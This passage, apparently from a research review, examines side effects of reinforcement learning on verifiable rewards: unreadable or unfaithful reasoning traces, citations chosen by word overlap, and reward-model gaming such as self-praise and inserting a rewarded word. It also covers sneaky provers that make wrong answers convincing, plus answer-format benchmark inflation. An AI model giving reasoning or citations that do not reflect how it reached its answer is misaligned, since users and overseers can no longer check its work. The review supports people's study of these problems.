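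Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correctness alone. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solution, without changing the answer, so that a small verifier could check it. As in the earlier method, a sneaky version of the translator had the task of making wrong answers convincing. They gave this version the correct answer so that it could avoid that answer without having to solve the problem.

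On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. The paper's version of the older method, in which one model does both jobs, scored 22.3%. Before training, the model scored 9.6%.

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the first two accuracy figures could hardly have differed. It matters more whether the explanations became clearer, and Kim and Lee did not test that on people. They observed that the outputs generally became shorter and more structured over two rounds of training.

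The 22.3% figure may also exaggerate the problem with the older method. Kim and Lee used far smaller models than OpenAI did, with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator, and their single model lost about 35 points, compared with about 20 for OpenAI's. They acknowledge that their model could not reason before writing its proof, which could have been another main cause of the loss.

Separating the solver from the translator may also make errors harder for readers to catch than in the solver's untidy original, if the translator makes every solution look equally well argued. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a translator that keeps the solver's answers has to write those up too. Kim and Lee's reward penalises a translation that scores unusually well with the verifier when the solver is wrong, but they did not measure whether readers could spot the wrong answers.

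### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI also had a readability problem in a much larger training run. In January 2025, it described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. DeepSeek-AI gave these faults as a main reason for developing a second model, DeepSeek-R1.

To train DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of long, readable reasoning. It then returned to reinforcement learning with an added reward for language consistency, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning trace that were in the target language. For an English question, a trace with 90 English words out of 100 would earn 0.9. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people preferred the more readable result.

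DeepSeek-AI next sampled many solutions from this model and removed those with mixed languages or long, disorderly passages. It then fine-tuned the original base model on the remaining solutions, along with examples of writing, factual question answering and other general tasks. The last stage of reinforcement learning used both checkers and preference reward models. DeepSeek-R1's readable responses followed several changes, so they don't show that adding a single term to the reward is enough to make a model trained with RLVR write readably.

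The small drop in accuracy suggests that mixing languages helped the model slightly, or at least that forbidding it hindered the model. This is a modest example of a quality that competes with correctness. A program can compute the language-consistency reward, but like the checker, the reward doesn't measure clarity, so a confused paragraph written entirely in English receives the full reward.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides weaker evidence than the OpenAI experiment that RLVR makes writing less clear. Kirchner and colleagues started with a model whose solutions people could follow, while DeepSeek-AI started with a base model that nobody had fine-tuned to give readable answers. R1-Zero's faults may therefore show only that correctness rewards failed to teach good presentation. The language-consistency reward also applied to the reasoning trace, and a user who saw only the final response might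 not have noticed language switches there.

### Whether the reasoning leads to the answer

Readable reasoning may still have little connection to the answer that follows it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* defines two measures of this connection and tracks them during RLVR training.

Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on what it has written. The researchers cut a trace of $T$ tokens off after $k$ tokens and made the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability it then gives to the answer it eventually chose, and $p_T$ the probability after the full trace. The score is

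$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 95% before it has written anything, and the figure stays there throughout. The score is then zero, and the reasoning made no difference to the answer.

Sufficiency measures whether the trace contains enough to reach an answer. The researchers deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. A trace passes if both attempts produce the same answer. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

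After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics task, causal importance had fallen on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On a task that required a series of changes to a grid of numbers, for example, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a general plan that showed none of the intermediate grids. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its trace, a phrase copied from the prompt's template.

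The researchers suspected that the models could solve many of these tasks without written reasoning, so they trained a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended up very low, the direct answers were about as accurate. On the other tasks, the models trained with reasoning scored about 18 points higher. This fits the theory that RLVR strengthens a step only where it helps produce the correct answer.

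Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger gains in sufficiency, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation with causal importance was only 0.17, which could easily be chance. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 points. The pattern was different in a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, where sufficiency generally improved but neither measure correlated significantly with accuracy.

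Results were better in a separate run on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51. The traces also became longer, clearer and more detailed. RLVR can therefore improve written reasoning when a weak model can succeed only by learning to reason.

This is compatible with the OpenAI result, partly because the starting points were so different. OpenAI's model was already fairly good at its problems, and its training continued until the solutions reached the length limit. The readers also differed. In the smallest model tested, longer traces scored higher on both measures. GPT-4o-mini can extract an answer from a long trace without tiring, but a person with 45 seconds may find the same length a hindrance.

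The researchers also found two ways to correct the problem and make the reasoning more informative. Fine-tuning on a small number of worked examples before RLVR raised both measures, as did adding either measure to the reward. With the added reward, final accuracy was similar to that of ordinary RLVR. The added reward did not help on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers.

All of these measurements concern the trace. The prompt told the model to put only the final answer in the part addressed to the user. A person who read only that part would get more accurate answers with no visible loss, but would have no explanation. If they opened the trace to check an answer, it would often contain little that they could check.

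### Correct answers with contradictory reasoning

Sometimes a model's reasoning points to a different answer from the one it gives. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, studied this in a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text. In one example, the model works out that X is −11 but gives 10 as its final answer. Because 10 is the reference answer, a correctness-only reward gives the response full credit.

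Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on image-based problems and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. An LLM judge read each trace and decided whether it supported the final answer. Answers that were correct but inconsistent with their reasoning rose from 1.7% to 6.2% of all responses, while answers that were both correct and consistent barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%.

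This is very close to the break-even case from the previous section. Before training, 96.5% of the correct answers had consistent reasoning. At the higher accuracy, a drop to 88.2% would have cancelled the gain for someone who needed to rely on the reasoning, and the share dropped to 88.4%. That person gained almost nothing, while someone who only wanted the answer gained more than four points.

The share of answers that were both correct and consistent peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps, then fell to 47.4% by step 140 as contradictions became more common. Stopping early would have kept more of the benefit, but a developer who tracked only accuracy would have had little reason to stop.

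Multiple-choice questions may have made the problem worse, because a model can reach a value that isn't among the options and then pick the nearest one. Training rewards this whenever the guess is right. But correct answers with contradictory reasoning also rose on open-ended questions, from 0.2% to 3.1%.

The judge made some mistakes, which make the exact rates uncertain. It had no access to the images, so when the options were part of a picture, it sometimes concluded that a description of the right option contradicted the matching letter. It also flagged some responses in which the model had changed its answer late and with little explanation. The first kind of mistake is unlikely to explain the rise on open-ended questions, which have no option letters.

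Training on GSM8K, which contains only text, had the opposite effect. Jia and colleagues found that accuracy on the same five benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, while correct but inconsistent answers fell from 1.9% to 1.2%. The two training sets differ in more than the presence of images, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. It does show that RLVR doesn't always make answers less consistent with the reasoning.

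Jia and colleagues also tried to reward better reasoning directly. For each question, an LLM judge ranked only the responses the checker accepted. Suppose four pass, and the judge ranks one first, ties two in the middle and ranks one last. Their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, whereas ordinary RLVR would give each a 1. A wrong answer still earns 0.

With the ranking, accuracy rose to 55.9% and correct answers that didn't match their reasoning fell to 1.2%, with no sign of a legibility tax. But a language model judged the reasoning during both training and the final test, and the researchers inspected only selected cases by hand. They showed that the reasoning agreed with the answer more often, but did not establish that people found it easier to follow.

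### Citations in search answers

For a user who never sees the trace, a citation may be the only way to check an answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether RLVR makes models more likely to cite the passages they used. The models answer from retrieved passages and cite a source for each sentence. Such a model can write an answer first and then cite whichever passage looks similar, even if it didn't use that passage.

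To test for this, Khan and Bhuyan had a model answer a question from five passages and cite one of them. They then copied four consecutive words from the answer into a passage the model had not cited and ran the model again. The original source was still available, so a model that cited passages for their meaning would have no reason to switch citations.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*, and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the edited summary, which had originally mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. In a real product, a user who followed that citation could find familiar words but no evidence for the claim.

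They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other groups had trained from it using RLVR. The table gives the share of cited sentences for which each model switched to the altered passage.

| Question set | Starting model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
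| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was reliably better than the starting model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search switched three percentage points more often. It was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the answer, or when they planted the words in a passage from an unrelated question.

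The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so a large improvement or decline is unlikely, but smaller ones are possible. Overall, the reward seems to have neither helped nor harmed citation quality. The starting model already had the fault in about one cited sentence in seven on two of the sets, and training for correct answers did not remove it.

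The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents had also had extra practice on retrieval tasks. A model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning would have been a better baseline. The agents were also trained to search repeatedly, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Perhaps because it would normally have searched again, Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the starting model.

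Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that switched its citation may not have ignored its sources. They had prompted each model to use only the passages provided, and the altered passage contained some of the answer's words, so citing it could have been a clumsy attempt to follow that instruction. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often each explanation applied.

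## Tests of trained models in chat, writing and unclear requests

Many chatbot requests, such as those for an email, a meal plan or an essay outline, have no answer that a program can check. Bhaskar and colleagues tested how four models trained to reason about mathematics handled such requests. They used three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark, all scored by LLM judges.

WildBench has 1,024 prompts from real users. A judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 on a scale from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better). AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and its score is how often a judge prefers the model's response to GPT-4's, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard v2 has 500 harder queries from users, and in the writing benchmark models write 96 story chapters. The table shows results for the mathematics models, two ordinary chat models, and the weakest and strongest of the four models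 that Bhaskar and colleagues trained for comparison.

| Model | Type | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics, by imitation | −29.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 40.1 | 8.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mathematics, by imitation | −10.2 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 60.0 | 19.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (Qwen2.5-7B) | Mathematics, by RLVR | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 | 25.5 |
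| OpenThinker2-7B | Mathematics, by imitation | 15.8 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary chat | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary chat | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLMT | Trained for comparison | 31.0 | 54.0 | 19.1 | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RLMT | Trained for comparison | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 | 84.3 | 54.1 |

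Bhaskar and colleagues report that their models scored 10 to 25 points higher than the mathematics models on average, though the gaps between individual pairs range from 5 to 46 points. They had trained their own models on chat, so this lead is unsurprising. The mathematics models had mixed results against ordinary chat models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B came within two points of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and OpenThinker2-7B beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by more than seven points.

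These scores are also weak evidence about RLVR itself, because three of the four mathematics models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The exception is SimpleRL-Zoo, which scored 17 points below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WildBench but slightly above it on creative writing. Its developers started from a base model, which had not been trained to chat. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the Qwen2.5-7B base model at −65.8 on WildBench and 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, so training on mathematics seems to have coincided with a large improvement in chat. Much of that improvement may just be the model learning to answer the question and then stop. All of the models also have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may apply more of what they learn from mathematics to other requests.

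### Reasoning with a preference reward

The mathematics models might do badly in chat because long reasoning doesn't suit ordinary requests. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by keeping the reasoning trace and replacing the checker with a preference reward model. They call the method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), and its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

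The model writes a trace $z$ before its response $y$, as in RLVR, and a reward model scores the response, as in RLHF.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 examples of a plan followed by a response, both written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then ran GRPO on about 7,500 prompts, mostly from real conversations, with eight responses per prompt. The reward model scored only the final response. When it also scored the reasoning trace, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

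Each of these models has a counterpart trained without reasoning. The counterpart learned from the same prompts and Gemini responses, with the plans removed, and then went through ordinary RLHF with the same reward model. Differences between the two therefore come from the reasoning. The table gives averages over the three chat benchmarks.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned, no trace | Fine-tuned, with trace | After RLHF, no trace | After RLMT, with trace |
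|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

By the end of training, reasoning gave models an advantage of 3 to 8 points. In the two base models, the advantage was already there after fine-tuning and then shrank, while in the two Instruct models it grew during reinforcement learning. The preference reward had a larger effect than reasoning, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25 points without any reasoning trace.

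However, reasoning lowered the Llama-3.1-8B model's creative writing score from 84.2 to 80.9. The benefit of reasoning also depended on training. When the researchers told the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before answering, without training it to do so, its AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 42.0 to 21.8. Still, a model can learn to reason usefully about an essay outline or a travel plan, and the traces can be short. They averaged about 260 tokens, whereas mathematics often takes thousands.

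If reasoning isn't the obstacle, the reward or the training questions could be. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this directly by training copies of one fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 120 steps with reinforcement learning on mathematics with a checker, on chat with the reward model, or on an even mixture of the two.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
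| Mathematics only (RLVR) | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat only (RLMT) | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Mixture | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

The study's clearest evidence about RLVR is that accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 hard problems, rose by about six points while the chat scores hardly moved. Someone who wanted help with an email would have found the better mathematics model no more or less useful. The run was too short to show what happens over the thousands of steps that laboratories use.

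The mixture kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and most of the improvement on WildBench, which suggests that the two goals do not conflict much. Training in sequence worked less well. When Bhaskar and colleagues applied their method to OpenThinker2-7B, its average rose only from 37.4 to 40.5, still below the average of a Qwen model that had never been specialised in mathematics.

The mathematics run and the chat run used different prompts as well as different rewards. With the same reward model, replacing the conversational prompts with a random sample from Tülu 3's training data cut the chat average from 35.4 to 25.5. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the many mathematics and jailbreak prompts in that data. Some of the apparent effect of a narrow reward may therefore come from training on a narrow range of prompts, which is closer to Sutskever's explanation.

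The reliance on LLM judges is a weakness, because a model trained against one automatic grader may learn habits that another also rewards. The reasoning models did pick up such habits during reinforcement learning. The share of responses with self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response", rose by 22 percentage points with reasoning and 11 without. The share with closing lines meant to draw another message from the user rose by 23 and 18 points. Bhaskar and colleagues also deliberately made the reward flawed by adding a bonus for the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of responses from the reasoning model and 19% from the matching model without reasoning, which caught up by step 100.

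A blind human ranking of responses to 50 WildBench prompts partly supported the judges' scores. The reasoning model beat its twin 62% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model 60% of the time. With only 50 prompts, those figures have a margin of error of about 13 points. The ranking also left out the mathematics models, so no person has confirmed their low scores.

### Following instructions

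Users often ask for an answer in a particular form, such as under 200 words, without jargon or as a table. Tu and colleagues say that models can become worse at following such instructions, and list this among the side effects they call the "RLVR tax". The others are overconfidence and a greater risk of jailbreaks and privacy leaks, since longer reasoning traces give attackers more text to target and can reveal more private data. For the effect on instructions, they cite two 2025 studies, by Fu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which found that models followed instructions less well when training emphasised long reasoning or purely checkable final answers. The problem was worst in long outputs.

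However, a program can check whether a model has followed many kinds of instruction, so RLVR can train for them directly. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built IFBench, a benchmark with 58 kinds of constraint that models are unlikely to have practised, such as putting three numbers in the 22nd sentence. Models tended to have learned a small set of familiar constraints and to do poorly on new ones, but RLVR on constraints improved their performance on the new ones too.

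Preference rewards can do worse than a checker on simple, verifiable instructions. IFEval is an older benchmark with constraints such as "do not use commas". In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on it fell from 75.6 to 72.3 after fine-tuning with reasoning, then to 57.1 after reinforcement learning with the preference reward. Without reasoning, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 70.8 to 61.2. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response obeys such an instruction. The same training made the model much better at chat but worse at following exact instructions. A checker could have helped, since even a one-line program can detect a comma.

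Instructions about manner are harder to check. A parent might ask for an explanation that a five-year-old could follow, and a reward based only on correctness gives no credit for that. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects a model's ability to adopt a persona, such as a carpenter or a kindergarten child. They first compared released models by telling them to act as a kindergartener while solving competition problems. According to an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sounded more like a kindergartener than Qwen3-32B in 50.2% of comparisons and less like one in 33.0%. Only the Qwen model had gone through RLVR, but the two models also come from different companies and differ fourfold in size.

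Oh and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K in different ways. RLVR raised accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over a range of personas, from 83.5% to 86.1%. The score for staying in character on PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark, fell from 3.19 to 3.06. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems did far more harm, lowering the role-playing score to 2.53 and accuracy to 75.8%. Training on a narrow set of problems can evidently harm role-playing with either method.

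Their explanation starts from the ideal solution to the objective with a KL penalty. Suppose each response has a style $s$, and let $\mu(s,x)$ be the starting model's chance of answering question $x$ correctly in that style. Training then changes the probability of the style according to

$$\pi^*(s\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)\,\big[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s,x)\big]$$

For example, suppose the starting model writes half of its answers in plain language and half in technical language, and gets 60% of the plain answers and 90% of the technical answers right. As the penalty $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the shares move towards 40% plain and 60% technical. Under these assumptions, RLVR can only make a style rarer to the extent that answers in that style are wrong more often, and the shift is modest unless the difference in accuracy is large. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that style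 and reasoning are harder to separate in a real model than in the formula.

As a remedy, they put a randomly chosen persona in front of each training question and still rewarded only correct answers. The role-playing score rose to 3.41, above its starting value, and accuracy was 86.4%. Since the reward did not depend on the persona, the improvement came from practising on more varied prompts.

RLVR also benefited users in these tests, because an unsuitable persona did less harm to the model's mathematics. On MATH-500, the starting model scored 28.6% under its worst persona. Ordinary RLVR raised that to 34.0%, and RLVR with mixed personas raised it to 41.0%.

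### Admitting ignorance

A correctness-only reward gives no credit for answering "I don't know", and there is some evidence that models trained this way give that answer less often. Tu and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2025), who found that refusal rates often fall sharply after RLVR, with models answering assertively instead of abstaining. Tu and colleagues also count unanswered factual questions themselves, and they report accuracy and calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) alongside that count.

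They measure calibration by the expected calibration error. This sorts $N$ answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. If a model's stated confidence is 80% for every answer and 20% of its answers are right, its calibration error is 0.6. The accuracy and calibration error in the table are calculated only on questions that all the compared models attempted.

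| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary chat | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary chat | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
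| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary chat | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The smaller reasoning models attempted far more questions with no gain in factual knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter imitator answered 1,034 more questions than the ordinary chat model. Even if it was as accurate on those as on the shared questions, about 925 of the extra answers would be wrong. Tu and colleagues treat fewer unanswered questions as better, but a user who can't check the answers would be better off with "I don't know" in most of these cases.

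Imitation alone produced almost all of the change at both 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The count is also an imperfect measure of honesty, because it includes every response from which the researchers could extract no answer. A rambling or badly formatted reply therefore counts the same as an admission of ignorance.

DeepSeek-R1 differs from the smaller models. It left far fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3, and it was more accurate and better calibrated on the questions both attempted. Its users got more correct answers and a somewhat better guide to which to trust. They probably got more wrong answers too, since Tu and colleagues report only modest accuracy on the questions that R1 attempted and V3 did not. DeepSeek-AI trained R1 with preference rewards as well as checkers, so the improvement in calibration could have come from either.

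### Asking for missing information

Users sometimes leave out information needed to answer their question, such as the distance when they ask how long a journey will take. The useful reply is to ask for the missing information, but training on complete problems with known answers never requires a model to do this.

*Reasoning While Asking* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants the largest value of $x-y$ when $2(x^2+y^2)=x+y$, but leaves out part of the problem. A conventional reasoning model assumed a condition the user hadn't given, wrote nearly 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and reached an answer that was consistent with its assumption but useless to the user.

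Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the weakest chat model in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison, to ask clarifying questions instead. They took reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, found the sentences where the model was least certain of its next words, and had GPT-4o-mini insert a clarifying question and a simulated reply at those points. They fine-tuned the 7B model on the edited traces, then ran reinforcement learning in which another language model played a user who had left something out and could answer questions about it.

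The reward is zero for a wrong final answer and a fixed amount $S$ for a correct one. A correct answer that follows $n$ clarifying questions also earns a bonus of

$$S\cdot\frac{N_{\max}-n}{N_{\max}-1}\cdot H$$

where $H$ is an LLM judge's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1, and $N_{\max}$ is the most turns the model may take. With a limit of five and a rating of 0.8, one question brings the total to $1.8S$ and three questions bring it to $1.4S$.

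The researchers then compared the model trained to ask questions with other models on school mathematics problems that had a necessary fact removed. Eight people talked with pairs of models, without being told which was which, and recorded about 500 preferences. They preferred the trained model in 52.45% of its comparisons with the original reasoning model and the original in 19.62%, and the rest were ties. The trained model also reached the right answer more often (59.38% against 30.93%) and in about half as many turns.

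The eight participants belonged to the research group. They didn't see the models' names, but they may well have guessed that the model asking questions was the one their colleagues had built. Every problem was also missing a fact, so the test always rewarded asking questions.

The trained model's lead was smaller in a parallel comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model tuned for mathematics. Participants preferred the trained model 34.52% of the time and the chat model 21.81%. The chat model reached the right answer in 47.37% of cases, compared with 30.93% for the reasoning model, though these two figures come from separate comparisons. The chat model's typical error was to make up a value for the missing fact, so chat models can also fail to ask. In another test with missing premises, based on GSM8K, the reasoning model scored 8.59% and GPT-4o-mini only 10.24%.

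Models should also avoid asking for clarification when a request is already clear. Chen and colleagues tested their model on reading questions that annotators had labelled as ambiguous or clear.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to ask | 49.48% | 70.52% |
| GPT-4o | 15.44% | 95.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.26% | 90.40% |

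The trained model caught three times as many ambiguous questions as GPT-4o, but it failed to answer nearly 30% of the clear ones directly. It makes the right choice more often than GPT-4o only when more than about 42% of questions are ambiguous. If most questions are clear, many people would find the model tiresome. The reward may be partly responsible, because asking a needless clarifying question can reduce the model's bonus for asking but never its basic reward.

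A large part of the improvement did not depend on that bonus. On simulated conversations about mathematics, the model scored 9.7% after fine-tuning and 32.7% after reinforcement learning with the full reward. When Chen and colleagues removed the bonus and rewarded only correct answers, it still reached 27.5%. As with the personas, much of the gain came from what the model practised on. A correctness-only reward can teach a model to ask for missing information, provided that the training problems leave some out and the model has someone to ask.

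### Judging everyday arguments

Training on mathematics might also affect how a model interprets ordinary language. Most people would accept the argument "You may have cake or fruit. Therefore, you may have cake." But it isn't valid in standard formal logic, where permission to do one of two things doesn't imply permission to do a particular one. Other arguments are valid but sound absurd, such as "You must be truthful. Therefore, you must be truthful or lie."

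*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge if the conclusions of 200 short arguments, of ten types, followed. Formal logic and everyday judgement disagree on 120 of them. All four reasoning models gave the expected answer on every one of the other 80, but on these 120 they mostly gave the answer that formal logic supports. The table shows how often two of the reasoning models gave the everyday answer, next to chat models from the same families that the researchers had told to reason step by step.

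| Model | Valid in logic but unacceptable in everyday use | Invalid in logic but acceptable in everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1, reasoning | 22.5% | 34.6% |
| Olmo 3.1, chat | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3, chat | 66.7% | 55.4% |

In one case, the Qwen3 chat model considered whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". It said no, partly because burning plastic at home is dangerous. That answer would suit a householder asking for advice, but not a student of logic, who would want the model to say yes.

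Users can partly correct the bias by asking. When Ozeki and colleagues told the models to judge as people naturally would, the Olmo reasoning model's share of everyday answers on the 120 disputed arguments rose from 31% to 75%, above the chat version's 64% under the same instruction. The Qwen3 reasoning model's share rose from 28% to 76%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models responded less and ended at about 50%. Ozeki and colleagues stress how limited this control is, but one added instruction made everyday answers the majority for Olmo and Qwen3. These models could still give the everyday reading but didn't do so by default. Few people would think to add such an instruction, so most would get the default.

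The two models in each pair share a base model but differ in post-training, and the study doesn't separate the effect of RLVR from that of the other stages. Its everyday answers also come from theories in logic and linguistics, applied by annotators trained in logic. Ozeki and colleagues leave open how far ordinary people would agree with each answer. For example, the study counts "It might be raining. Therefore, it might not be raining" as acceptable. The reasoning models accepted arguments of that type only 2.5% of the time, but some readers would reject the argument too.

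## Score gains that come from answer format, sampling or leaked questions

A benchmark score can rise even when the model's answers have hardly changed, for example because the model has learned to put them where the scoring program checks for them. A person reading the response gains little or nothing from that.

### Where the program looks for the answer

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When asked for the average speed of a girl who runs 100 metres, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with an ordinary sentence that gives option B, 5 m/s. SimpleRL-Zoo, a version of that model trained by RLVR on mathematics, ends with B in a box. Both answers are correct, but an answer extractor, the program that finds the answer in the text, credits only the second if it recognises only boxed answers.

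On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, RLVR raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points when the extractor accepted only answers in a box. Lyu then rescored the same responses with an extractor that also accepts answers outside the box, such as a letter after "the answer is" or alone on a line. It applies the same rules to both models and marks a response wrong if it finds no answer. The gain shrank to 9.8 points. Lyu calls the other 20.8 points, or 68% of the original gain, the format gain.

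Even 9.8 points probably overstates the improvement. Lyu's extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the extractor from Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code found the correct answer, usually because the base model had written out the whole option on its own line. Lyu also used language models to grade the responses to 80 of the questions, and under that grading the base and trained models were each right 90% of the time.

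| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from RLVR on the same responses |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's | A box, then an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters anywhere in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line reading "Answer:" and a letter | −1.8 |

The prompt specified a boxed answer, so the trained model was better at following that one instruction. A developer whose software reads the box would benefit, but someone who just wanted to know the girl's speed could have used either response.

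Lyu extended the comparison to two more multiple-choice benchmarks and to four pairs of models, each a model with about 7 billion parameters before and after RLVR. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. When language models replaced Lyu's extractor on a sample of the responses, the figure was 77%, though no person has checked their readings.

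These percentages depend heavily on the extractor. Format accounted for 56% of the gain measured with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor and about 84% with the two extractors that read only boxed answers. SimpleRL-Zoo's developers based their own evaluation on the Qwen2.5-Math code, and Lyu does not offer 82% as an estimate for their published results. But the same problem could easily affect other evaluations. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 multiple-choice results from outside the training domain, at least 13 of which relied on a program to read answers from generated text.

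The effect almost vanished on mathematics benchmarks, which are closest to the training tasks. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both models boxed at least 96% of the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, so a box-only extractor missed few of them.

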